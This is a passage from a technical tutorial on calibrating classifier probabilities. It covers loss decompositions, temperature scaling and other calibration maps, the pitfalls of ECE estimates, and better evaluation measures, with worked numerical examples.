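The calibration error is the extra loss from reporting f(X) instead of C. It cannot be negative, because a proper loss is lowest when the reported probabilities equal the true ones. The refinement error is the loss that remains when the network reports C, and it is small when each prediction nearly determines the class.

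| Loss | Calibration error (average of) | Refinement error (average of) |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Σ C_k ln(C_k/f_k) | −Σ C_k ln C_k |
| Brier score | Σ (f_k − C_k)² | Σ C_k(1 − C_k) |

For log loss, these are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the entropy. Frederick Sanders introduced the split for the Brier score in 1963, and Jochen Bröcker extended it to all proper losses in 2009.

For the 100 two-class predictions made at 95%, suppose that the network predicts each class 50 times and is right 40 times for each. Then C gives the predicted class 80%, and

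$$\begin{aligned}
\text{calibration error} &= 0.8\ln\frac{0.80}{0.95} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.20}{0.05} \approx 0.140,\\
\text{refinement error} &= -0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.500.
\end{aligned}$$

The two parts add up to the original log loss of 0.640. For the Brier score, the split is 0.365 = 0.045 + 0.320. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss to 0.500, so in this example it removed all of the calibration error.

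### The lowest loss that any map can reach

That outcome is an instance of a general result. *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves that for any proper loss,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{refinement error} &= \min_g\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)],\\
\text{calibration error} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)] - \min_g\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)],
\end{aligned}$$

where g ranges over all calibration maps, however complicated (technically, all measurable functions). The proof is short. A map g takes only the probability vector as input, so all inputs with the same prediction p receive the same new vector g(p), and their average loss is ℓ(g(p), C). Because the loss is proper, this is at least ℓ(C, C), and the map that sends each p to its C attains the minimum.

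This ideal map is unknown in practice because computing it would require the true frequency behind every possible prediction. Fitting a map from a restricted family on a calibration set approximates it. The loss after fitting estimates refinement error, and the drop in loss estimates calibration error. This also makes it possible to use refinement error alone to decide when to stop training.

A restricted family may not contain the ideal map. In the earlier two-bin example, the ideal map lowers the first group's confidence from 95% to 80% and raises the second group's from 70% to 75%. No temperature can move them in opposite directions. If the frequencies are the same for both predicted classes, the calibration error is 0.086 and the refinement error is 0.525. The best temperature, 1.88, removes 0.067 of the calibration error and leaves 0.019.

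Temperature scaling is sometimes the ideal correction. *Rethinking Early Stopping* analyses two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. A linear model gives class 1 the probability σ(w·x). Its refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, while its calibration error also depends on the length. Changing the temperature rescales w, so the right temperature brings the calibration error to zero. If one class is more common, the correction also needs a constant added to the logit, which can change predictions.

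### Why no map can lower refinement error

Suppose someone applies a map g and then looks for the best second map h to apply to the result. The two maps together form a single map of the original prediction, and the minimum over all single maps is already the refinement error of f. Hence

$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(g(f(X))), Y)] \;\ge\; \min_h\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(f(X)), Y)],$$

so the refinement error after calibration is at least what it was before. If g is one-to-one, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same one, a second map can undo it, and the two sides are equal. Temperature scaling is one-to-one for this purpose. Raising the corrected probabilities to the power T and renormalising them recovers the originals.

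A map that merges predictions can increase the total loss. Berta and colleagues give the extreme case of a map that always outputs the class frequencies in the calibration set, whatever the network predicts. For the 100 predictions, both classes are equally common, so this map outputs 50% every time. Its outputs are calibrated, but the refinement error rises from 0.500 to ln 2 (about 0.693), which is more than the total loss before any correction.

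A calibration map can preserve refinement error without preserving accuracy, and vice versa. Adding a constant to one class's logit leaves refinement error unchanged because the map is one-to-one, but it can change predictions. In the two-bin example, assigning 78% confidence to every predicted class changes no predictions, but it merges the two groups and raises refinement error from 0.525 to 0.527. Temperature scaling preserves both accuracy and refinement error.

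Refinement error is the sum of irreducible loss and grouping loss. Suppose that 60 of the 100 inputs are clear images, which the network always classifies correctly, and 40 are blurred ones, on which it is right half the time. It still reports 95% for all of them. A model that took the blur into account could report 100% on the clear images and 50% on the blurred ones. If nothing in the blurred images reveals the class, that model's log loss of 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.277, is the irreducible loss. The remaining 0.223 of the refinement error is the grouping loss, which arises because the network gives the same probabilities to inputs whose true class probabilities differ. No calibration map can remove the grouping loss, because the network's output is identical for the clear and blurred images.

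### What happens on new data

Temperature scaling preserves the original network's generalisation in the limited sense that its error rate is unchanged on every dataset, including data that look nothing like the calibration set. The weights are frozen, so the network computes the same logits as before. Its decision regions, the sets of inputs it assigns to each class, also stay the same.

The fitted temperature is estimated from a finite sample and can be wrong for other data. If we apply the toy network to easier data, where its 95% predictions are right 95% of the time, the temperature of 2.12 still lowers them to 80%. Accuracy remains 95%, but the probabilities become worse, and the log loss rises from 0.20 to 0.29.

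### Thresholds and unequal costs

Decisions often depend on confidence as well as the predicted class. Suppose a hospital sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a physician. Before the correction, all 100 predictions in the toy example skip review. Afterward, they all have 80% confidence, so they all go to the physician.

Errors that differ in harm have a similar effect. Suppose the two classes are "healthy" and "ill", and missing an illness is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment. Treating then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of illness exceeds 10%. If the network predicts "healthy" with 95% confidence, its probability of illness is 5%, and the patient is not treated. If temperature scaling raises that probability to 20%, the patient is treated, although the predicted class is still "healthy". If 20% is the true frequency of illness, this change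 reduces the expected harm per patient from 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, in units of one unnecessary treatment.

With two classes, one could get the same decisions from the uncorrected network by moving the threshold, here from 10% to just under 1%. Calibration lets one compute the threshold from the costs instead of searching for it.

### Ranking one input against another

Temperature scaling keeps the order of classes within one input, but not always the order of confidence between inputs. If g_k is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class k, the confidence is

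$$\hat P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne \text{top}} e^{-g_k/T}}.$$

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. It rises with that gap at every temperature, so changing the temperature never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. With three or more classes, confidence depends on several gaps, and changing the temperature can change that order.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
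|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.691 |
| (6, 4, −10) | 0.881 | 0.731 |

The first input has two classes with logits 3 below the top one. The second has only one class close enough to matter, with a logit 2 below the top. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the smallest gap, so the first input has higher confidence. Raising the temperature increases the influence of classes further from the top, and the first input has two of them. Above T = 1/ln 2, about 1.44, the second input has higher confidence.

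### Abstaining on uncertain cases

A selective classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, in which case it may pass the input to a person. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs. With a fixed threshold, temperature scaling changes the coverage, as in the hospital example. If the coverage is fixed, for example at the most confident 80% of inputs, confidence affects selective accuracy only through how it ranks the inputs.

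Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective accuracy with that of a perfect ranking, which places every correct prediction before every wrong one. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, a perfect ranking gives a selective accuracy of 100% at any coverage up to a, and a/c at a higher coverage c. They attribute the shortfall to several sources, including inherently unpredictable labels, the limits of the model and ranking error. The ranking error is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong share of the inputs:

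$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \text{accuracy on the best share } c \;-\; \text{accuracy on the share } c \text{ actually answered}.$$

The "best" share consists of the inputs on which the classifier's prediction is most likely to be right.

In the example with 60 clear and 40 blurred images, all the confidences are equal, so the classifier can only choose which 80 images to answer at random, and its selective accuracy is 80%. Answering the 60 clear images and 20 of the blurred ones would give 70 right out of 80, or 87.5%. A perfect ranking would give 100%. Ranking error accounts for 7.5 points of the 20-point shortfall, and the unpredictable labels of the blurred images account for the other 12.5. Temperature scaling lowers every confidence from 95% to 80%, but the confidences stay equal, so the shortfall doesn't change.

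Rabanser and Papernot cite one paper that found that calibration can make abstention worse and another that found that temperature scaling improved it. They argue that the effect depends on whether the calibration method changes the ranking of predictions by confidence. Temperature scaling can change this ranking when there are three or more classes, but it rarely does. In their experiments on artificial data and on image and language benchmarks, calibration improved but the ranking changed little. To improve the ranking, they recommend scores that draw on the network's internal features or combine several models. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

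When the output has only two options, temperature scaling cannot change how items rank by confidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, finds that one fitted temperature improves calibration but leaves the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the whole curve of error against coverage unchanged. For all six models, abstaining on the least confident half of the items gave an error rate 0.074 to 0.135 lower than abstaining at random. The benefit was larger for models whose confidence better separated right from wrong answers, and it did not track the ECE. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* likewise found that scaling the stated confidence in medical answers left the curve unchanged.

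### The size of conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

1. Define a score for each pair of input and class, with higher scores for classes that fit the network's output less well.
2. Compute the score of the true class on n new labelled examples, and take as threshold roughly the 90th percentile. With n = 1,000, it is the 901st smallest score.
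3. For a new input, output every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The guarantee requires only that the labelled examples and the new inputs be exchangeable, for instance independent draws from the same source. It holds for any score, with or without temperature scaling, though the size of the sets can change.

In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer tested three scores at a coverage target of 90%. The least ambiguous classifier (LAC) score is one minus the probability of the class. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the class being scored. Regularised APS (RAPS) adds a penalty for low-ranked classes. The average set sizes before and after temperature scaling were as follows:

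| Dataset and network | T | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

Coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the target throughout. Set sizes hardly changed with LAC, but the two adaptive methods produced much larger sets on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the sets grew for about a third of the inputs, stayed the same for about half and shrank slightly for the rest, so the increase was not due to a few extreme inputs.

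Raising the temperature usually makes APS prediction sets larger, which is surprising because one might expect better probabilities to make them smaller. A higher temperature lowers the total probability of the top classes, which lowers both the APS scores and the threshold. Sets grow if the totals for a typical input fall more than the threshold does. They usually do, because the threshold is determined by hard inputs, whose probabilities are already spread out and so change less.

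Suppose APS adds classes, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold. The threshold comes from a hard example with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 whose true class is third, so it is 0.9. An easy input with probabilities 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 then needs only one class. At T = 2, the threshold falls to 0.84, but the easy input's top probability falls to 0.66 and its top two classes total only 0.81, so its set needs three classes.

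The larger sets can make coverage more even across classes. Even with a guarantee of 90% coverage overall, some classes can be covered much less often than others. On CIFAR-100, Dabah and Tirer measured how far coverage was from 90% in the worst 5% of classes. Temperature scaling reduced the average deviation from 12.6 to 9.0 points with APS and from 11.7 to 7.9 with RAPS. LAC showed no clear trend.

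Dabah and Tirer also varied the temperature from 0.3 to 2 without regard to calibration. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, higher temperatures gave the adaptive methods larger sets and more even coverage across classes. The published version of *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2025) adds that the overall trend is not monotonic and gives a theory to explain it. The temperature that calibrates the probabilities may not give the most useful sets, so Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures on the same frozen logits, one for the reported confidence and one for the prediction sets.

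## How can one tell whether a calibration map has helped?

Researchers usually judge a calibration map by whether it lowers the ECE on test data. The ECE is hard to estimate, and even its exact value would not show whether the map has helped, because a map can reduce the ECE to zero by discarding information.

### How the bins change the answer

Errors within a bin can cancel. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 1,000 two-class predictions. Of these, 450 have 52% confidence and are all wrong, and 550 have 58% confidence and are all right. With ten bins of equal width, they all fall in the 50% to 60% bin, where average confidence is 55.3% and accuracy is 55%, so the ECE is only 0.003. A bin boundary at 55% would separate the two groups and raise the ECE to 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

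Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can only understate the true calibration error. For any choice of bins, they could construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true error at least 0.49. The effect also appears in practice. They recalibrated an image network and measured its error on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (They took the root of the mean squared gap, and found the same pattern with the ECE.)

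Even the exact calibration error can jump when predictions barely change. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, consider two equally common inputs, one always in class 0 and the other always in class 1. A model that gives class 1 a probability of 50% on both is perfectly calibrated. If the probabilities shift to 49.9% for the first input and 50.1% for the second, class 1 occurs 0% and 100% of the time at those predictions, and the calibration error rises from zero to 0.499. A binned estimate with an even number of equal-width bins also rises to 0.499, because the bin boundary at 50% separates the two predictions. With an odd number of bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the estimate stays at zero.

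These choices affect which map seems best. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight calibration maps on CIFAR-10 by 32 variants of ECE. Temperature scaling came first by the usual ECE, which uses bins of equal width, but fifth when each bin held the same number of predictions. When they varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, the resulting rankings had an average correlation with one another of 0.37 for equal-width bins and 0.59 for equally filled ones, where 1 means identical rankings.

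### How small test sets inflate the error

With limited data, sampling noise pushes the ECE upward. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins never cancel. Suppose a map gives each of 100 predictions a confidence very close to 80%, and each prediction has that chance of being right. The true calibration error is zero, but the expected ECE is about 0.03 with one bin and about 0.10 with ten bins of ten predictions. Using fewer bins reduces this false error but can hide real errors.

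*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias in calibration error estimates using simulated predictions whose true error was known. The bias grew as the true error shrank, so it is worst for the well-calibrated outputs that a good map produces. Equally filled bins had less bias than equal-width ones. Reliably detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably.

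Roelofs and colleagues chose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling for each of ten image networks. Choosing the map with the lowest expected calibration error matched their best estimate of the right choice for only three networks. Choosing by a different estimate of calibration error matched it for seven. This estimate uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, and the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

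One can also subtract the expected noise. For the squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m))}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

If 84 of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence happen to be right, the squared gap is 0.0016, and the correction lowers it to 0.0002. With the correction, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. The correction does not account for errors that cancel within a bin.

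### What the usual ECE leaves out

The usual ECE pools all predicted classes, so overconfidence in one class can offset underconfidence in another. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues found that histogram binning cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. The error fell only from 0.224 to 0.181 when they computed it separately for each class and then averaged.

The ECE also leaves out every probability except the highest one in each prediction. Nixon and colleagues trained simple models on data with a growing share of random labels. As the labels became noisier, the models put more probability on the second- and third-ranked classes, so the ECE left out more of the relevant probabilities.

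### The constant-confidence counterexample

A perfect estimator of calibration error would still have a blind spot. Suppose half of a network's predictions are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, and the network reports exactly these confidences. A map now keeps every predicted class but replaces every confidence with the overall accuracy, 75%. Accuracy is unchanged. Calibration error is still zero, because 75% of the predictions made at 75% are right. But the mean squared error between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) rises:

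$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before: } & \tfrac12(0.9\times0.1)+\tfrac12(0.6\times0.4)=0.165,\\
\text{after: } & 0.75\times0.25=0.1875.
\end{aligned}$$

With two classes, this is half the Brier score. The loss matters in practice, for example in a hospital that sends predictions with confidence below 80% to a physician. Before the change, the more reliable half of the predictions could skip review. Afterwards, the confidence no longer distinguishes the two halves, so the physician has to review every prediction.

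Such a map can even improve the ECE. If the network had reported 96% and 66%, its ECE would have been 0.06. The constant map would reduce the ECE to zero but raise the squared error from 0.169 to 0.1875.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this trick on a Vision Transformer. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, used that number as the confidence for every prediction, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. The results on 40,000 test photographs were as follows:

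| Map | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant map, which gives every prediction the same confidence, beats every serious method when judged only by accuracy and ECE. It got the same near-perfect score with equally filled bins and with a smoothed version of the ECE, so estimating calibration error better does not solve the problem. Log loss and the Brier score both reveal the map's flaw.

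The log loss somewhat overstates the harm done by a constant confidence. About 1.31 of the 1.45 comes from the wrong predictions, where the true class receives only 0.015% because the remaining probability is divided equally among the other classes. A constant map that kept the proportions among those classes would have a lower log loss. The Brier score still gets much worse, even though it hardly depends on that division.

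Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and the ECE or closely related metrics, though they do not dispute those papers' findings. They also warn against computing a loss from the confidence alone when there are many classes. If a model with 1,000 classes is always wrong, with a confidence of 0.2%, the squared error between its confidence and its correctness is only 0.000004, but its Brier score over the whole probability vector is about 1.

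### Post-hoc improvement

A better test is the change in a proper loss. Berta and colleagues, in *CalArena*, define the post-hoc improvement of a map g as the average test loss before the map minus the average test loss after it:

$$\Phi_\ell(g)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(g(f(x_i)),y_i)$$

A positive value means that the map helped. Since the loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, the expected improvement is

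$$\text{fall in calibration error}\;-\;\text{rise in refinement error}.$$

No map can lower a fixed network's refinement error, so any real drop in loss must come from lower calibration error, which must have fallen by at least as much as the loss. In the Vision Transformer experiment, temperature scaling improved the Brier score by 0.008, while the constant map worsened it by 0.048.

This reasoning does not apply to comparisons between networks, since one network may have a lower loss simply because it separates the classes better. The improvement in loss also does not measure how much calibration error remains.

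Chance can also produce a small drop. For the toy network, lowering the confidence from 95% to 80% improves the average Brier score by 0.045. The score improves by 0.525 on each wrong prediction and worsens by 0.075 on each right one. With 100 test examples, the 95% margin of error is about 0.047, so zero improvement is still just within the margin. With 1,000 examples, the margin falls to 0.015.

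Berta and colleagues use the Brier score as their main loss because the average log loss becomes infinite if a method assigns zero probability to the true class of even one test example. This happened with histogram binning and isotonic regression in the table.

The Brier score also has a drawback when rare events matter. Reporting 1% for an event with a true probability of 0.1% raises the expected Brier score by the same amount as reporting 30.9% for one with a true probability of 30%. The error on the rare event raises the expected log loss about 35 times as much as the other error does. *CalArena* therefore reports both losses. It includes the ECE only as a diagnostic, since maps based on bins tended to do well on it while worsening the Brier score.

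### Smooth calibration error

Post-hoc improvement compares maps, but users may also want to know how far the corrected probabilities still are from the truth. Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster proposed in 2008, answers a version of this question without bins. For a predicted probability P of an event and its outcome Y (1 or 0), it is

$$\max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,w(P)\,(Y-P)\,],$$

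where w ranges over functions from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. The function w looks for predictions that are consistently too high or too low. Because w changes only gradually, opposite errors at nearly equal predictions largely cancel. In the example with probabilities of 49.9% and 50.1%, the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005, while the ordinary calibration error is 0.499. For the 100 predictions at 95%, w = −1 everywhere gives 0.15, the same as the ECE.

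Small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in smooth calibration error. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proves that moving the predictions by 0.01 on average changes it by at most 0.02. Błasiok and colleagues relate it to the distance from calibration, the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. Up to constant factors, smooth calibration error lies between the square of this distance and the distance itself. They compute smooth calibration error with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, which takes more work than sorting predictions into bins.

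*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) proposes a related measure. At each confidence level, it takes a weighted average of the differences between outcome and confidence, with most weight on nearby predictions, and then averages the absolute values over all levels. It uses the one averaging width that equals the resulting error. Bisection can find this width because a wider window gives a lower error, so the user has nothing to tune. The free Python package relplot, by the same authors, draws the accompanying smooth reliability diagram with uncertainty bands.

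Both measures apply to two-class problems or to the top class only, and neither estimates the ECE that older papers report. If bins are necessary, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting the boundaries at random and adding the average bin width to the result. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but with 15 equal-width bins the added width is 0.067, which is more than the total error of many corrected networks.

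### Variational estimators

One can estimate the error that remains after calibration by fitting a second map and measuring how much further it lowers a proper loss, as in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, extended this approach from squared gaps and similar measures to absolute gaps, the kind the ECE uses. For two classes, their estimator works as follows:

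1. Split the test set into five parts.
2. Fit a second map on four parts, using the probabilities under evaluation as its input.
3. For each probability p in the fifth part, check whether the second map would raise or lower it. Record Y − p if it would raise it and p − Y if it would lower it.
4. Repeat for the other parts and average all the recorded values.

If a second map lowers the confidence of the 100 uncorrected predictions at 95%, each of the 80 right predictions counts as −0.05 and each of the 20 wrong ones as 0.95. The estimate is the average of these values, 0.15, which equals the calibration error. It is the same whether the second map lowers the confidence to 80% or to 90%, because it depends only on the direction of the change. If the direction is wrong, the estimate falls. Since the second map is fitted without the labels used to evaluate it, the estimate is on average at most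 the true error, whereas noise inflates the binned ECE.

Berta, Braun and colleagues tested the method on 344 tabular classifiers, for which they generated new labels from known probabilities. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, and its estimate was typically 72% of the true absolute error. A kernel method, the only earlier alternative in that comparison, overestimated the error 99% of the time. With two classes, V-ECE's estimate was typically 84% of the true error, but it was no more accurate than an ECE with bins that held equal numbers of examples. For squared errors, its estimate was only 37% of the true value with two classes and 30% with more.

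The default second map combines temperature scaling with boosted decision trees. It takes 1.6 to 2.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop, which is fast enough for one evaluation but adds up over thousands. The estimator can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which the ECE cannot. Its estimates tend to be too low, so a value near zero does not prove that a model is calibrated.

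### A reporting protocol

The following procedure avoids these problems.

1. Fit the map on the calibration set and settle every choice, including the number of bins, before looking at the test set.
2. Report accuracy before and after. If a supposedly accuracy-preserving map changes it, look for ties, rounding or a bug.
3. Report the Brier score and log loss of the full probability vector before and after. Choose between maps by the improvement in Brier score, or in log loss if small probabilities matter.
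4. Give a confidence interval for the improvement. Resample the test examples many times and compute both losses on the same examples each time.
5. Include the uncorrected network and the constant-confidence map as baselines. If the constant map wins on some measure, do not use that measure to choose a map.
6. Estimate the remaining error with V-ECE or, for the top class, SmoothECE. If comparison with older papers requires the ECE, use equally filled bins, state their number and the size of the test set, and repeat the calculation with several bin counts.
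7. Draw a reliability diagram together with the distribution of confidences, so that readers can see how many predictions lie behind each gap.

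## Which calibration maps work best?

Temperature scaling has one parameter, so with two classes it can only raise all confidences or lower them all. Other maps can correct errors that differ between confidence levels or between classes, but they have more parameters to estimate from the same small calibration set. The largest comparison to date favours logistic maps with two or three parameters for two-class problems. For three or more classes, it favours a map in which each class's score can affect every other's, provided a suitable penalty keeps the parameters small.

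With two classes, let p be the probability the network gives to class 1, and let s = ln(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds.

### Bins and steps

Histogram binning divides the range of p into M bins and replaces every p in a bin with the share of that bin's calibration examples that belong to class 1. These M shares are its parameters. If a bin covers 0.8 to 0.9 and 35 of its 50 calibration examples belong to class 1, new predictions of 0.81 and 0.89 both become 0.70. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of examples. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) averages the results of many binnings, giving more weight to those that fit the calibration data well.

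Isotonic regression lets the data determine the bins. It looks for the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error on the calibration set, using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the examples by p and treat each label (1 for class 1, 0 otherwise) as a block of its own.
2. If a block's average is higher than the next block's, merge the two and average all their labels.
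3. Repeat until the averages never decrease.

| p | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two merges | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The map has one parameter per step, and the number of steps depends on the data. In this example, it changes a prediction of 0.9 to 1.0 based on two data points. If a later prediction of 0.9 turns out wrong, its log loss is infinite.

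Two variants soften these steps. Centred isotonic regression places each block's average at its mean p and joins these points with straight lines. In the example, it maps 0.3 to 0.20 and 0.4 to 0.30, whereas ordinary isotonic regression maps both to 0.33. Venn–Abers calibration adds the new input to the calibration set and fits isotonic regression twice, once with label 0 and once with label 1. It then combines the two results, p₀ and p₁, into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). For a new prediction of 0.95, p₀ is 2/3 and p₁ is 1, which gives 75% instead of 100%.

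### Logistic curves and splines

Platt scaling has two parameters and outputs

$$\sigma(a\,s + c).$$

Here a acts as an inverse temperature, and c shifts all predictions towards one class. Setting c to zero gives temperature scaling. Some software applies the curve to p instead of s. Then no choice of a and c leaves every p unchanged, so this version distorts the output of an already calibrated classifier.

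Beta calibration has three parameters:

$$\sigma\bigl(a\ln p - b\ln(1-p) + c\bigr), \qquad a, b \ge 0.$$

Beta calibration follows from assuming that p has a beta distribution within each class. If a equals b, the map is Platt scaling. If they differ, it can correct the two classes by different amounts. The earlier two-class counterexample, which raised 90% predictions more for one class than for the other, is beta calibration with a = 2, b = 1 and c = ln 2.

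Quadratic scaling adds a squared term, σ(γs² + as + c). Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, derived it from a model in which the log-odds follow a normal distribution within each class. If d₁ and d₀ are the standard deviations for the two classes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2d_0^2} - \frac{1}{2d_1^2}.$$

Platt scaling is exact when the spreads are equal, because γ is then zero, but neither it nor temperature scaling can be exact when the spreads differ. A quadratic map is more flexible, but its curve eventually turns back. Suppose the classes are equally common, class 1 has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and class 0 has mean −2 and standard deviation 1. The ideal map is then σ(0.375s² + 2.5s + 0.81), which is lowest at s = −3.3, an original probability of about 3.4%. Below that point, a lower original probability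 leads to a higher corrected one. This is right under the model, since the more widely spread class dominates at both extremes, but few people would expect it of a calibration map.

Spline calibration fits a smooth function S, made of cubic pieces, without assuming a particular curve. It minimises the loss on the calibration set plus a penalty, λ∫S″(p)² dp. The second derivative S″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so a large λ forces a nearly straight line and a small λ lets the curve follow noise. The effective number of parameters depends on λ.

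### Vectors, matrices and mixtures

In the earlier batch of animal pictures, the network gave 30% to dog and 10% to fox, but the true shares were 10% dog and 30% fox. Temperature scaling can't correct this because it preserves the order of the classes, and dog has to fall below fox. Vector scaling can change the order because it replaces each logit z_k with a_k z_k + b_k. Subtracting ln 3 from the dog logit and adding ln 3 to the fox logit gives exactly the true shares.

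Matrix scaling fits the general linear map Wz + b. If a network overrates "dog" whenever "wolf" also has a high score, one entry of W can lower the dog logit in proportion to the wolf logit. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) likens matrix scaling to adding another fully connected layer, with the same risk of overfitting. Dirichlet calibration, which extends beta calibration to several classes, applies the matrix formula to the log-probabilities and penalises b and the off-diagonal entries of W.

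Ensemble temperature scaling is the weighted average of temperature-scaled, original and uniform probabilities described earlier, with weights that sum to one:

$$w_1\,\pi_k(T) + w_2\,\pi_k + w_3\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

The number of parameters grows with the number of classes for some of these maps but not for others:

| Map | Parameters | With 10 classes | With 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
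| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 20 | 200 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | K² + K | 110 | 10,100 |

### One class against the rest

Any two-class map also works with more classes if one fits a separate map for each class. The map g_k takes the predicted probability of class k and estimates how often the true class is k. To correct a new prediction, one applies all K maps and divides each result by their sum.

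Calibrating each class with its own map can change the predicted class. Suppose a network gives three classes 50%, 40% and 10%. If g₁, the map for class 1, lowers 50% to 35% and the other two maps change nothing, the results are 35%, 40% and 10%. Dividing by their sum gives 41%, 47% and 12%, so the prediction switches from class 1 to class 2. This improves accuracy if the network overrates class 1, but hurts it if g₁ has fitted noise.

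Noise is a serious problem when there are many classes. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that, with 25,000 calibration images from ImageNet, each class's map is fitted to only 25 examples of that class and 24,975 of the others.

On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues found in *CalArena* that histogram binning with ten equally filled bins reduced accuracy by an average of 74 percentage points. For any class, the top bin holds 10% of the images, but only 0.1% of all images belong to the class, so the corrected probability cannot exceed about 1%. Each image also falls into the top bin of 100 classes on average. Many classes therefore end up with nearly equal probabilities, and the choice among them is almost arbitrary.

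### The top-versus-all repair

If only the confidence matters, one two-class map can replace all K of them. The top-versus-all method asks whether the prediction is right:

1. Record the predicted class and the confidence for each calibration example.
2. Label the example 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fit a single two-class map from confidence to this label.
4. For a new input, keep the network's predicted class and pass only its confidence through the map.

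The map does not affect which class is predicted, so accuracy cannot change. The labels are also much better balanced. For example, a network with 80% accuracy makes 20,000 right and 5,000 wrong predictions on the same 25,000 images.

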